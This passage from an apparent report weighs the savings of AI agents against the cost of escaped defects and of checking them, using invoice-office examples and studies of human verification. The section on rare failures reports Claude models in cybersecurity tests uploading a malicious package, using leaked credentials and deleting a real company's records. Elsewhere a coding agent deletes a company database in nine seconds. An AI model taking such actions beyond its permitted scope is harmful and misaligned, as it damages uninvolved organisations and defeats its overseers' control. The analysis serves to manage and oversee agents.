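Measured savings also depend on what would have happened without the agent. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, at an hour each. AI halves the time for a pull request, so she now writes four documents and eight pull requests. She is 33 per cent more productive measured by her old list of tasks, which would take six hours with AI, and 50 per cent more productive measured by her new list, which would have taken 12 hours without it.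 If she divides her time sensibly, the gain in the value of her work is between these two figures.

The gap widens when AI greatly shortens a task. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the same method gives gains of 67 per cent on the old tasks and 200 per cent on the new ones. People then start doing things that were not worth doing before, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". In a sample of eight pull requests from the Claude Code study, the person who made them would have skipped three and a half without AI. Those accounted for about 47 per cent of the estimated time to do all eight by hand. Counting all that time as saved would have nearly doubled the apparent benefit.

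METR (2026) found a similar difference when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. Their median estimate was that AI had made them three times as fast, but their median estimates of how much it had multiplied the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and the earlier trial is a reason to doubt even the lower figures.

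An AI agent may save less time when the person it is compared with already uses AI. Zeinali and colleagues tested GLM 5.2, a model from Z.ai, on the GDPval tasks without human help. Compared with experts working without AI, it saved 98 minutes and produced about $72 of net value per task. Compared with experts who used AI, the time saved fell by 65 per cent, to about 34 minutes, and the net value fell by 70 per cent, to about $22, because the assisted experts worked faster and their results were harder to match. Another AI model judged these comparisons and agreed with human experts in only 23 of 32 cases, so the exact figures are uncertain.

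Zeinali and colleagues subtracted the model's running time from these savings, but not the time a person would need to review its work, which GDPval put at 109 minutes. Subtracting that too would turn the 98 minutes saved into a loss of 11, and the 34 minutes into a loss of 75. This is only a rough check, because the two studies weighted the tasks differently and a company might not review everything. Still, the model's effect appears to range from 98 minutes saved per task to 75 minutes lost, depending on the assumptions.

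The time saved also depends on who would otherwise do the work. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) reports an experiment in which product managers with an AI design tool finished a set of tasks in about a third less time than managers without it. That almost made up for their usual disadvantage against professional designers. The tool would save a good deal of time for a company whose managers do their own design work, but perhaps none for a company that could give the work to a designer. It would still free the designer for other work.

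The invoice office can see the effect in its own costs. Suppose an experienced clerk, paid $30 an hour, spends a total of 20 minutes on an answer written with the agent, so the clerk's time costs $10. The figures below are invented, and all the answers are equally good.

| Alternative to the agent | Cost of the alternative | Result of using the agent instead |
|---|---|---|
| The same clerk working alone for 30 minutes | $15.00 | gain of $5.00 |
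| The same clerk using AI only to find the records, for 18 minutes | $9.00 | loss of $1.00 |
| A junior clerk at $18 an hour for 25 minutes, plus 4 minutes of checking by the experienced clerk | $9.50 | loss of $0.50 |
| No answer, where an answer would be worth $6 | nothing | loss of $4.00 |

The agent's performance is identical in every row. Before the trial, an office should therefore decide what it would really do without the agent and use that as the alternative. If two alternatives are realistic, the office can randomly assign tasks to three groups instead of two. A trial of speed cannot test the last row of the table, so the office has to judge beforehand whether an answer is worth writing.

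## Putting a price on failures

A trial can show how many defects escape, but the office still has to work out what each one costs. It can do this before the agent makes any expensive mistakes, because its clerks will have made similar ones already. The office can take twenty or so past errors and ask everyone who dealt with them how long they spent on each.

### Tracing an escaped defect

For each error, the office should record who found it and when, what people had to undo, and what they couldn't. Errors found later usually cost more, because people act on the wrong answer until somebody notices. These invented figures show how the 600 minutes in the invoice example might arise.

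| Who finds the error, and when | Share of escaped defects | What people have to undo | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier, the same day | 60% | The answer itself | 40 minutes |
| Accounts staff, at the end of the month | 30% | A promised payment that both firms have entered in their books | 520 minutes |
| An auditor, months later | 10% | A payment the company did not owe | 4,200 minutes |

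The average error takes 600 minutes, but most take only 40. The 10 per cent that lead to a payment account for 70 per cent of the total. A sample of twenty errors has about a one-in-eight chance of including none of these, so the office should also ask staff about the worst errors of the past few years and estimate how often they happen.

If the company never gets the payment back, the office should add the lost money to the cost of staff time. Some errors go unnoticed, such as a small overpayment that the supplier keeps, and the office can only estimate those by rechecking a random sample of old answers.

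Irreversible harm is harder to price. If an agent sends one supplier's bank details to another, the company can warn the first supplier but cannot take the details back. To price the mistake, the company could estimate what it would pay to prevent it. If nobody can name a sensible figure, denying the agent access to bank details would be better than including a guess in the average.

Errors in a consultant's report can end up in the version its client publishes. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by Deloitte in July 2025. According to Newsday (2025), the report contained apparently AI-generated errors, including an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to papers that do not exist. An academic outside both organisations noticed the errors and alerted the media. Correspondence from the department includes a journalist's enquiry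 about an academic's concerns and a deputy secretary's request that Deloitte respond the same day.

Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, a department spokesperson told CFO Dive. The refund understates the full cost because it excludes Deloitte's work on a corrected version and the time officials and the academic spent on the problem.

### The break-even defect cost

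An office may be able to decide about an agent without knowing the downstream cost exactly. The **break-even defect cost** is the time the agent saves per task divided by the extra escaped defects per task. In the notation used earlier,

break-even defect cost = (*T* − *S*) ÷ (*e* − *e*₀)

If the agent saves time but lets through more defects, it pays only when a defect costs less than the value of the time saved divided by the number of extra defects. Lijo proposes this measure, adapting it from health economics, where analysts divide the extra cost of a treatment by the extra health it produces.

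Suppose the office's trial finds that a clerk takes 28.3 minutes per answer with the agent and 30 minutes alone. With the agent, 3.4 per cent of answers go out with a defect, because the drafts are so slow to check that the clerk stops before finding every error. Working alone, the clerk lets through 1 per cent. The break-even defect cost is then

(30 − 28.3) ÷ (0.034 − 0.01) = 1.7 ÷ 0.024 ≈ 71 minutes

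The agent is worth using only if a defect causes less than about 71 minutes of trouble, and here it causes 600. Each answer saves the clerk 1.7 minutes but adds an average of 14.4 minutes of trouble later, for a net loss of 12.7 minutes. An office that based its estimate on the most common kind of error, which causes 40 minutes of trouble, would wrongly conclude that the agent was worth using.

The conclusion does not depend on measuring defects very precisely. With 770 answers in each group, the true excess in defects could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 to 3.9 percentage points. If the 1.7 minutes saved is accurate, the break-even point is between about 44 and 180 minutes per extra defect, still far below 600. At 600 minutes per extra defect, the agent would save time overall only if it let through fewer than three extra defects per thousand answers.

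Lijo also applies the measure to an experiment with management consultants, on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants working alone took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5 per cent of them got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes, and 70.6 per cent were right. A third group, who also received an overview of how to prompt the model, took 26.2 minutes, and 60 per cent were right. The break-even cost was just under 50 minutes for both groups that used GPT-4, so the model was worth using only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer within that time, which is not much longer than the task took without it. The result can't be applied to current agents, because GPT-4 is an old model and the task was deliberately unsuitable.

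The test reverses for an agent that is slower but more accurate. If an agent adds three minutes to each answer and removes one defect per hundred answers, it is worth using when a defect does more harm than losing 300 minutes.

### Failures too rare to measure

This calculation works when defects are common enough to count and no single defect is large enough to outweigh the rest. Suppose an agent saves $5 on each of 5,000 answers a year, but each time has a one-in-50,000 chance of paying a forged invoice for $500,000. The expected loss from forged invoices is $10 per answer, twice the saving, so the agent loses money on average. Yet about nine in ten offices using it would make no such payment that year, and each of them would report a gain of $25,000.

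A trial of 770 answers would have less than a 2 per cent chance of including even one of these failures. An office would need about 150,000 answers without one, or 30 years of work, to be 95 per cent confident that they happened less often than once in 50,000 answers. Even if it knew the rate, it could not judge from the average loss whether the company could survive losing $500,000 in one day.

Some failures would not show up in an error rate, no matter how many tasks an office checked. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model was told to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that people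 use to install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed the company was part of the exercise, and deleted records there.

An error rate for these tests would measure how often the model failed to find the secret, but not the harm to organisations that had no part in the test. Anthropic's audits before release had also given no warning of behaviour this serious. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published in July, described three of the incidents, but the company took until August to find the fourth, which had happened in January.

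Any failure rate calculated from these incidents, which involved seven test runs, depends mostly on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious, a rate of one in 69 million. Its first search covered only about 141,000 transcripts, all from cybersecurity tests in which it thought the model might have reached the internet, and found six of the seven runs, a rate of one in 23,500. Neither rate is much use for prediction, because the danger arose from an unusual combination of circumstances. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

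These models were instructed to attack a target and ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. An agent that answers invoice queries has no instructions to attack anything, but an accounts office can also misconfigure an agent and give it more access than intended.

### Limiting the size of a loss

An office can limit the cost of a large failure even if it cannot measure how often one will happen. If the agent in the forged-invoice example could pay no more than $5,000 without a person's approval, the expected loss would fall from $10 to 10 cents per answer. Even if the failure were ten times as common as the office thought, the expected loss would be only $1 per answer. The time people spend on approvals counts as supervision.

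A spending limit should also cover the agent's own running cost. *Amazon's $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI's runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million using Claude to match author records to product listings. The job ran 860 per cent over budget and failed, and nobody noticed the overspending for five months. If the $1.8 million was the whole bill, the budget was about $190,000, and a limit that stopped the job at twice its budget would have kept the loss below $400,000. Amazon also overspent by about $541,000 on a financial auditing tool and $134,000 on a system meant to speed up deliveries. A low price per request does little to prevent overspending if nobody limits the number of requests. Uber capped its employees' use of AI after they spent a year's budget for Claude Code in four months, according to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026).

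Restricted permissions matter most where an agent acts too quickly for anyone to intervene. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes how a coding agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. A supervisor could hardly have read the command in that time. The invoice agent needs to read the accounts but not change them, and it can save its answers as drafts without permission to send them.

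Where an agent does need to act, the office can make its actions reversible, for example by holding outgoing payments until the next morning or keeping deleted records for a month. Somebody should test the backups, because they can fail. The Swedish broadcaster TV4 had to re-edit a whole season of a reality show and postpone it to 2027 after what it called human error and a failed backup, according to Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*.

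As Prada's title suggests, people may blame AI for a failure that had another cause. They may also leave AI out of the account of a failure it contributed to. Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone then deleted the reference. Published cases show roughly how large a loss can be, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often losses will happen.

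Insurance can cover part of the risk that remains. A $5,000 premium spread over 5,000 answers would add $1 to the running cost of each. The office should check that the policy covers mistakes by software working unattended, and up to what amount. A payout will not restore lost records or a supplier's trust. If no insurer will cover a job for less than the agent saves, the office has a good reason not to use the agent for that job.

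### Tank crews and weak links

The cost of poor work also depends on how each person's job affects the others. *Quality Soldiers* (Slackman, 1986), a report for the Congressional Budget Office, describes an Army study that compared each tank crew's results on a firing range with its members' AFQT scores, education and experience. The gunner's and commander's test scores made a significant difference, while the loader's and driver's did not.

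The analysts used their results to predict how many "tank-equivalent kills" crews would achieve in the older M-60 tank and the newer M-1.

| Gunner's AFQT category | Commander's AFQT category | M-60 | M-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | I | 10.2 | 12.8 |
| I | IV | 8.1 | 12.5 |
| IIIB | IIIB | 7.5 | 11.6 |
| IV | I | 7.4 | 10.9 |
| IV | IV | 5.8 | 10.7 |

In the M-60, having a Category IV commander instead of a Category I commander lowered the predicted score by about a fifth, whether the gunner was in Category I or Category IV. In the M-1, the same change of commander lowered it by only about 2 per cent, but the same change of gunner lowered it by about 15 per cent. The lowest-scoring M-1 crew was predicted to do slightly better than the highest-scoring M-60 crew, so the equipment made more difference than the choice of crew. These are statistical estimates from one kind of exercise, and Slackman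 was unsure whether they would apply to other teams.

Fernandez cites a RAND review of research on small groups, which distinguishes tasks where the least able member largely determines the result from tasks where the most able member does. Fernandez's example of the first kind, a bottleneck, is an inexperienced driver whose erratic movements cancel out the gunner's skill. The Army's finding that drivers' test scores did not matter does not contradict this, because a driver can score well and still be inexperienced. The M-60 falls between the two extremes, since a strong gunner only partly made up for a weak commander.

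Paying an invoice is a bottleneck task, because a mistake in the supplier, the amount or the bank account spoils the payment. If a payment takes ten such steps and an agent gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, about one payment in ten will go wrong. Looking for a missing delivery note is the opposite, since one successful search is enough. If three agents each have a 60 per cent chance of finding the note and their failures are independent, at least one will find it 94 per cent of the time. Copies of the same agent would probably do worse, because they tend to fail on the same cases. The failed searches cost very little if a clerk can quickly recognise the right note.

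The office should estimate the cost of an error separately for each place where it uses the agent. A wrong date in a summary may take a minute to fix if the clerk has the original letter open. The same agent could cause days of work by entering a wrong account number in a record that the payment system relies on.

### Costs passed to colleagues

The break-even test can give the wrong answer if a department counts only its own time. Suppose an escaped defect takes up 600 minutes, of which the accounts department spends only 60 and the purchasing department and the supplier spend the rest. Since 60 is below the break-even point of 71 minutes, the agent looks worthwhile to the accounts department. At 100 answers a week, that department saves 26 minutes a week, but purchasing and the supplier together lose almost 22 hours.

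*AI Debt* (2026) compares this to borrowing, except that one person takes on the debt and someone else often has to repay it. It gives examples from courts, schools and academic publishing, and proposes that organisations keep registers of unchecked AI work and give rights to the people who receive it. Something similar happens when people send AI-written code to open-source projects, whose reviewers are often unpaid.

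Several companies have tried to measure the burden with surveys, which Gaetano summarises.

| Sponsor | Finding |
|---|---|
| Sage, which sells accounting software | 48 per cent of finance professionals spent at least 15 hours a week on verification, and 19 per cent more than 30 |
| Insightsoftware, which also sells accounting software | 20 per cent often had extra work checking AI output, and 63 per cent sometimes did |
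| Foxit, which sells document software | Executives saved 4.6 hours a week and spent 4 hours 20 minutes checking; other users saved 3.6 hours and spent 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Workday, which sells personnel and finance software | Correcting and rewriting poor output used up 37 per cent of the time AI saved |
| BetterUp, a coaching company, with the Stanford Social Media Lab | 40 per cent of 1,150 US employees had received "workslop" in the previous month |

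"Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks good but does little to advance the task. In the BetterUp survey, about 40 per cent of it passed between colleagues at the same level, 18 per cent went from staff to their managers, and 16 per cent went from managers to their staff.

The exact figures are not very reliable. The sponsors sell products or services to employers, and Sage's report recommends choosing AI whose work people can easily review. The surveys also rely on people's own estimates, which were badly wrong in METR's first trial. Foxit's results imply that executives gained 16 minutes a week and other users lost 14, but such small differences between rough guesses mean very little. Thirty hours is most of a working week, so some of Sage's respondents may have counted checks that finance departments would do anyway.

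The BetterUp figure measures how many people received at least one piece of workslop, not how much time they lost. Recipients may also have guessed wrongly that a colleague had used AI, and colleagues sent one another poor work before they had AI. The surveys make it plausible that the burden is widespread, but an office cannot use them to work out its own downstream cost.

An office can get a better figure by putting a reference number on every answer, whether or not a clerk used the agent. Anyone who later corrects an answer can record the minutes against its number, and the company can charge that time to the department that sent the answer. The accounts department would then see the other 540 minutes in its own figures.

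## How much to check, and when checking does not pay

Once the office knows how much time an escaped defect wastes, it can compare three ways of handling an invoice query. A clerk can write the answer by hand, send the agent's draft unchecked, or check the draft first. Writing by hand takes 30 minutes, and 1 per cent of those answers go out with a defect, which adds an average of 6 minutes per answer later, for a total of 36. Sending a draft unchecked takes the clerk 6 minutes, but one draft in ten has a defect, which adds an average of 60 minutes per answer, for a total of 66. The total for checking first depends on how long the clerk checks and how many defects she finds in that time.

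### Inspect everything or nothing

Factories face a simpler version of this choice when they decide whether to test parts from suppliers. The statistician W. Edwards Deming showed that, under certain conditions, a factory should test either every part or none. If testing a part costs *k*₁ and repairing a product built with a defective part costs *k*₂, testing pays when

share of parts that are defective > *k*₁ ÷ *k*₂

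Testing one more part costs *k*₁ and saves, on average, the defective share times *k*₂. If every part is equally likely to be defective, testing is worth the same for each one, so there is no reason to test only some.

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) gives two examples from Deming's book *Out of the Crisis*. A television maker spent 30 cents testing each integrated circuit, and a defective circuit cost $30 to fix in a finished set. Testing would have paid if more than 1 per cent of the circuits were defective, but only 0.015 per cent were. The company tested them all anyway, which wasted nearly $18 on each television. In a department store, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so it paid to check every transaction even though only one in a thousand was wrong.

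The rule assumes that a test always finds the defect and that the defective share is stable. Papadakis (1985) stressed that the parts must not include batches made while the supplier's process was out of control. A factory that stops testing therefore still has to sample some parts to learn whether the share has changed. Deming hoped that suppliers would improve until testing every part became unnecessary, but in several of the manufacturing cases Papadakis examined, that had not happened after a long time. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, accepts the formula but notes that the cost of letting a defect through is hard to estimate, because most of it is damage to the company's reputation.

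In an office, the rule suits checks that take a fixed time and give a clear result, such as comparing a bank account number with the supplier's record. Suppose a full check of an invoice answer took 12 minutes and found every defect. Finding a defect would save 590 minutes (the 600 minutes of trouble it would otherwise cause, less 10 to repair it), so checking every draft would save time overall if more than about 2 per cent were defective.

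Applying the rule to an average defect rate can waste time. Suppose two thirds of the queries are routine, with 1 per cent of drafts defective, and a third are disputed, with 28 per cent defective. The office should check only the disputed drafts, because a 12-minute check of a routine draft saves only 5.9 minutes on average. If it applied the rule to the overall defect rate of 10 per cent, it would check every draft.

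An office's ability to pick out risky drafts may matter as much as the agent's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's.

### How long to check a draft

A clerk can check a written answer for a long or a short time and may miss the defect either way. Lijo therefore models checking as a search. If a draft has a defect, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

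chance of finding it = 1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

where κ is the average search time in minutes. With κ at 5, the clerk finds 63 per cent of defects in the first five minutes, 86 per cent within ten and 95 per cent within fifteen. Lijo takes the formula from a 1946 report on search that B. O. Koopman wrote for the US Navy.

Let *R* be the minutes needed to repair a defect that the clerk finds. With an error rate of *q* and a downstream cost of *c*, the expected time from when the draft arrives is

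*V* + *q* × (chance of finding) × *R* + *q* × (chance of missing) × *c*

Another minute of checking adds one minute to this sum. In return, it may turn a missed defect into a repaired one, which saves *c* − *R* minutes. After *V* minutes of checking, the chance of finding a defect in the next minute is about (*q*/κ) × e^(−*V*/κ). That chance keeps falling, and the clerk should stop when the expected saving has dropped to the minute it costs:

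(*q*/κ) × e^(−*V*/κ) × (*c* − *R*) = 1

If even the first minute saves less than it costs, she should not check at all. Setting *V* to zero gives the **no-check threshold**, the error rate below which checking costs more than it saves:

no-check threshold = κ ÷ (*c* − *R*)

Above the threshold, solving for *V* gives

best checking time = κ × ln(*q* ÷ no-check threshold)

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the invoice example, with κ at 5, the threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85 per cent. One draft in ten is defective, so the clerk should check each draft for 5 × ln(11.8), or 12.3 minutes.

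With lower stakes, the same agent may need no checking. If the answers were internal notes and a mistake wasted 40 minutes, the threshold would be 5 ÷ 30, or about 17 per cent, well above the agent's error rate. Sending the notes unchecked would take 10 minutes each, including time lost to errors, compared with just over 30 by hand.

### Faster but not cleaner

The model has a surprising consequence for better agents. The table shows the invoice example at different error rates, with κ still at 5.

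| Drafts with a defect | Best checking time | Clerk's total time | Answers with an escaped defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 26.7 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 19.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 12.5 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 6.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 6.0 minutes | 0.5% |

The clerk stops checking a draft when the chance that it still contains a defect has fallen to 0.85 per cent. A better agent saves her a lot of time because she reaches that point sooner, but suppliers receive just as many wrong answers until the agent's error rate falls below that threshold. Above the threshold, fewer defects escape only if they become easier to find, cheaper to repair or more costly to miss.

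This result assumes that each draft has at most one defect that matters, that repairs introduce no new ones, and that the clerk knows the true error rate and decides in advance how long to check. Lijo calculates that if she instead stops as soon as she finds a defect, escaped defects rise slightly as the agent improves, from 0.60 per cent when 30 per cent of drafts are defective to 0.84 per cent when 2 per cent are. The share also drifts if the chance of finding a defect follows a different curve. If the clerk can complete the search, for instance by comparing all nine figures in a brief with their sources, no wrong figures need escape. Lijo has not tested the prediction on people.

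If the clerk counts only the 60 of the 600 minutes that fall on her own department, her threshold rises to 5 ÷ 50, or 10 per cent. That equals the agent's error rate, so she would send every draft unchecked. Her department would lose nothing, but the total time per answer would rise from 24 minutes to 66.

### The invoice query solved twice

Suppose two versions of the agent make equally many errors, but only one links each figure to the accounts. The search time is 5 minutes with the links and 20 without them.

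| Minutes per answer | By hand | Unchecked | Checked, κ = 5 | Checked, κ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, or instructing and waiting | 30.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Checking | none | none | 12.3 | 21.6 |
| Repairing | none | none | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| **Clerk's time** | **30.0** | **6.0** | **19.3** | **28.3** |
| Trouble from escaped defects | 6.0 | 60.0 | 5.1 | 20.3 |
| **Total** | **36.0** | **66.0** | **24.3** | **48.6** |
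| Answers with an escaped defect | 1% | 10% | 0.85% | 3.4% |

Counting only the time spent, both of the checked cases show a saving, since 19.3 and 28.3 minutes are each less than 30. When escaped defects are included, the agent with links saves almost 12 minutes per answer, while the agent without links, which failed the break-even test, loses almost 13. The two agents differ only in how hard their drafts are to check.

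More checking would not make the agent worth using in the harder case. Bringing escaped defects down to the 1 per cent that a clerk achieves by hand would take about 46 minutes of checking, longer than she would need to write the answer herself. On these figures, the agent is worth using only if the search time is below about 11 minutes. With κ at 20, a better agent would also be worth using if fewer than about 5 per cent of its drafts were defective.

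### Sudden switches

Once the search time passes 11 minutes, the clerk's best choice jumps from checking each draft for about 18 minutes to not using the agent. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows why such jumps are common. In its model, a worker decides how often to delegate to AI and how hard to check the results, weighing the chance of success against the effort. Each delegated task brings the same expected gain or loss, so a worker who gains from delegating one task gains from delegating them all. A small change in the AI or in the worker's skill can therefore move the worker abruptly between manual work, checked delegation and unchecked delegation.

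If an office counts every cost, switching between the two choices near the boundary makes little difference, because they cost almost the same there. Switching can matter much more to an employer whose workers count only their own costs, because those workers may switch at the wrong point.

In an example that Huang and colleagues use, the worker does 75 per cent of tasks correctly and the AI 65 per cent. Success is worth 14 units more to the worker than failure. Suppose doing a task by hand takes effort worth 1 unit, and the worker is too poor at spotting the AI's errors for checking to be worthwhile. Delegating saves that effort but lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, a loss of 1.4 units, so the worker does the task by hand. If the AI improves to 70 per cent, delegating loses only 0.7 units, and the worker starts to delegate everything. The share of tasks done correctly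 then falls from 75 to 70 per cent even though the AI has improved. This benefits the worker but probably harms an employer with more at stake.

The switch is more gradual if delegating a larger share of the work becomes increasingly costly. Huang and colleagues also fit their model to data on a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. With AI, the clinician took about a third less time per case but got 15 cases fully right instead of 17. The two-case difference could easily be chance, and they present the example as an illustration, not a test of the model.

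### The cost of over-trust

Workers who overestimate the AI delegate too much in this model as well. Lijo calculates how that mistake affects a checker. If the clerk believes that 1 per cent of the agent's drafts are defective when the true figure is 10 per cent, and κ is 5, she checks each draft for less than a minute. Her time per answer falls from 19.3 minutes to 7.0, but escaped defects rise tenfold, to 8.5 per cent, and the total cost rises from 24 minutes to 58.

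In general, if the clerk believes the error rate is *m* times lower than it is, and she still checks at least a little, the extra cost per task is

κ × (*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

Being too suspicious does much less harm than being too trusting. A clerk who wrongly believed that every draft was defective would check for too long but lose only about 7 minutes per answer, while a clerk who thought errors were ten times rarer than they were would lose 33.5. An office that is unsure of the error rate should therefore assume a fairly high one. The exact losses depend on the search formula, but under any detection curve the over-trusting clerk will never be slower than the suspicious one or let fewer defects through.

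Lijo tested this on AI reviewers. A Claude model checked one-page briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings. Some briefs had one planted error. The model could look up the source of any figure. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each wrong figure that reached the client as 10 hours, so looking up all nine was worthwhile if more than 4.5 per cent of briefs contained an error.

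When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it behaved as if following Deming's rule. In 96 per cent of reviews it looked up either none of the nine figures or all of them. At an error rate of 2 per cent, it looked up none in three quarters of reviews, and at 10 per cent or more it always looked up all nine. Lijo's model predicted a more gradual change.

In another test, 30 per cent of the briefs were defective, but Lijo told the reviewer that the figure was 3 per cent. The reviewer then looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When the reviewer knew the true rate, no briefs went out with a wrong figure. Based on the times given in the instructions, too much trust saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of trouble.

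The reviewer missed these figures because it didn't check them. Whenever it looked up a line that showed a figure was wrong, it corrected the figure. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the 3 per cent was unverified and then checked nothing. The test used one model, planted errors and explicit prices, so the results do not show how a clerk would behave.

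### How well people find an agent's errors

People often miss errors even when they look. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers short tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but still passed the automatic checks. The programmers knew those checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 per cent. In 79 per cent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

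Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time went on the repair, so the gap does not measure how much another five minutes of checking would have achieved. What they checked also mattered. In 65 of the 71 cases they went beyond the required checks, but in 23 of those they only did something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. One agent-written billing program ignored refunds, a fault that showed up immediately when tested with a charge and an equal refund but not when tested with a cancelled charge.

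Search time therefore depends on the checker's knowledge and on whether they think of the right test. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden defects and the six beginners 17 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. In the invoice example, the clerk finds 92 per cent of defects when κ is 5 and 66 per cent when it is 20. Those figures seem too high compared with the programmers' overall rate of 39 per cent, although Dissanayake and colleagues deliberately chose defects that were hard to see.

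In another experiment, 86 programmers judged whether assertions, which are statements in a program about what should be true when it runs, were correct. The programmers were right about 74 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases (Kaufman and Murali, 2026, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*). Explanations in plain English did not help overall.

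In a survey of 1,503 US adults reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), many said they checked AI output, for example against other online sources. Most of the programmers who missed defects had also checked it, so an office learns little from asking clerks whether they check.

Errors in AI work may also be harder to find than errors in a colleague's. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that developers train models on people's approval, which rewards work that looks correct to a reviewer. The paper is about AI safety research, where right answers are hard to establish. The problem should be smaller for invoices, because the clerk can check the draft against the accounts.

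### Rare errors and tired checkers

Lijo's model assumes that search time stays the same as the agent improves, but people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes this "prevalence effect" in jobs such as looking for abnormal blood cells, where people become more inclined to call each sample normal when few are abnormal. Adding a second checker may not solve the problem, because both checkers see equally few errors and become biased in the same direction.

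*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) concludes that verifying highly accurate output can cost more than verifying less accurate output, citing an analysis by Bastani and Cachon which found that keeping supervisors vigilant requires higher pay as AI becomes more accurate. How much this matters depends on how far search time rises. Suppose a better invoice agent cuts defective drafts from 10 to 3 per cent, but the clerk grows less alert and κ rises from 5 to 10. The total still falls slightly, from 24 minutes to 22, but the share of answers with an escaped defect doubles to 1.7 per cent.

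People may become less alert soon after they see the agent succeed. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

The evidence on tiredness is mixed. *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 US workers that linked heavy oversight of AI to 14 per cent more mental effort and 12 per cent more mental fatigue. The workers reported their own effort and fatigue, and those who oversee AI a lot may have more demanding jobs anyway.

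Experiments suggest that checking AI's work adds effort, but they disagree about whether AI raises or lowers the overall workload. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help in reading code raised programmers' mental workload, apparently because they had to understand the code and also judge the AI's explanation of it. *When Help Hurts*, a summary in the CHI 2026 map of an experiment with 60 people, reports that AI lowered workload but that the burden of verification partly explained a rise in stress and fatigue.

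It is also unclear how soon checkers' accuracy declines. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), people judging whether news items were genuine became less accurate after about 30 items. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) found no clear decline among people looking for signs of AI-assisted writing. Neither task is much like checking an invoice answer, so an office would learn more by comparing its own clerks' accuracy early and late in the day.

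### Making drafts easier to check

An office can improve its drafts or make them easier to check. In the harder invoice case, where κ is 20 and 10 per cent of drafts are defective, halving either number saves about 14 minutes per answer in total. Halving the share of defective drafts cuts the clerk's time from 28.3 minutes to 13.9, which accounts for the whole saving, and 3.4 per cent of answers still go out with a defect. Halving the search time saves the clerk less than 4 minutes, but it cuts escaped defects to 1.7 per cent and saves other people about 10 minutes. A department that counts only its own hours will therefore undervalue easier checking.

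Source links should lead to the original record, because a link to the agent's own summary only lets the clerk check one piece of the agent's work against another.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a more elaborate design on 12 people who judged answers that an agent had found on the web. The design listed each task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each to the evidence. People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new design, compared with 271 with the ordinary display. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77 per cent compared with 73. But when people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new design, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

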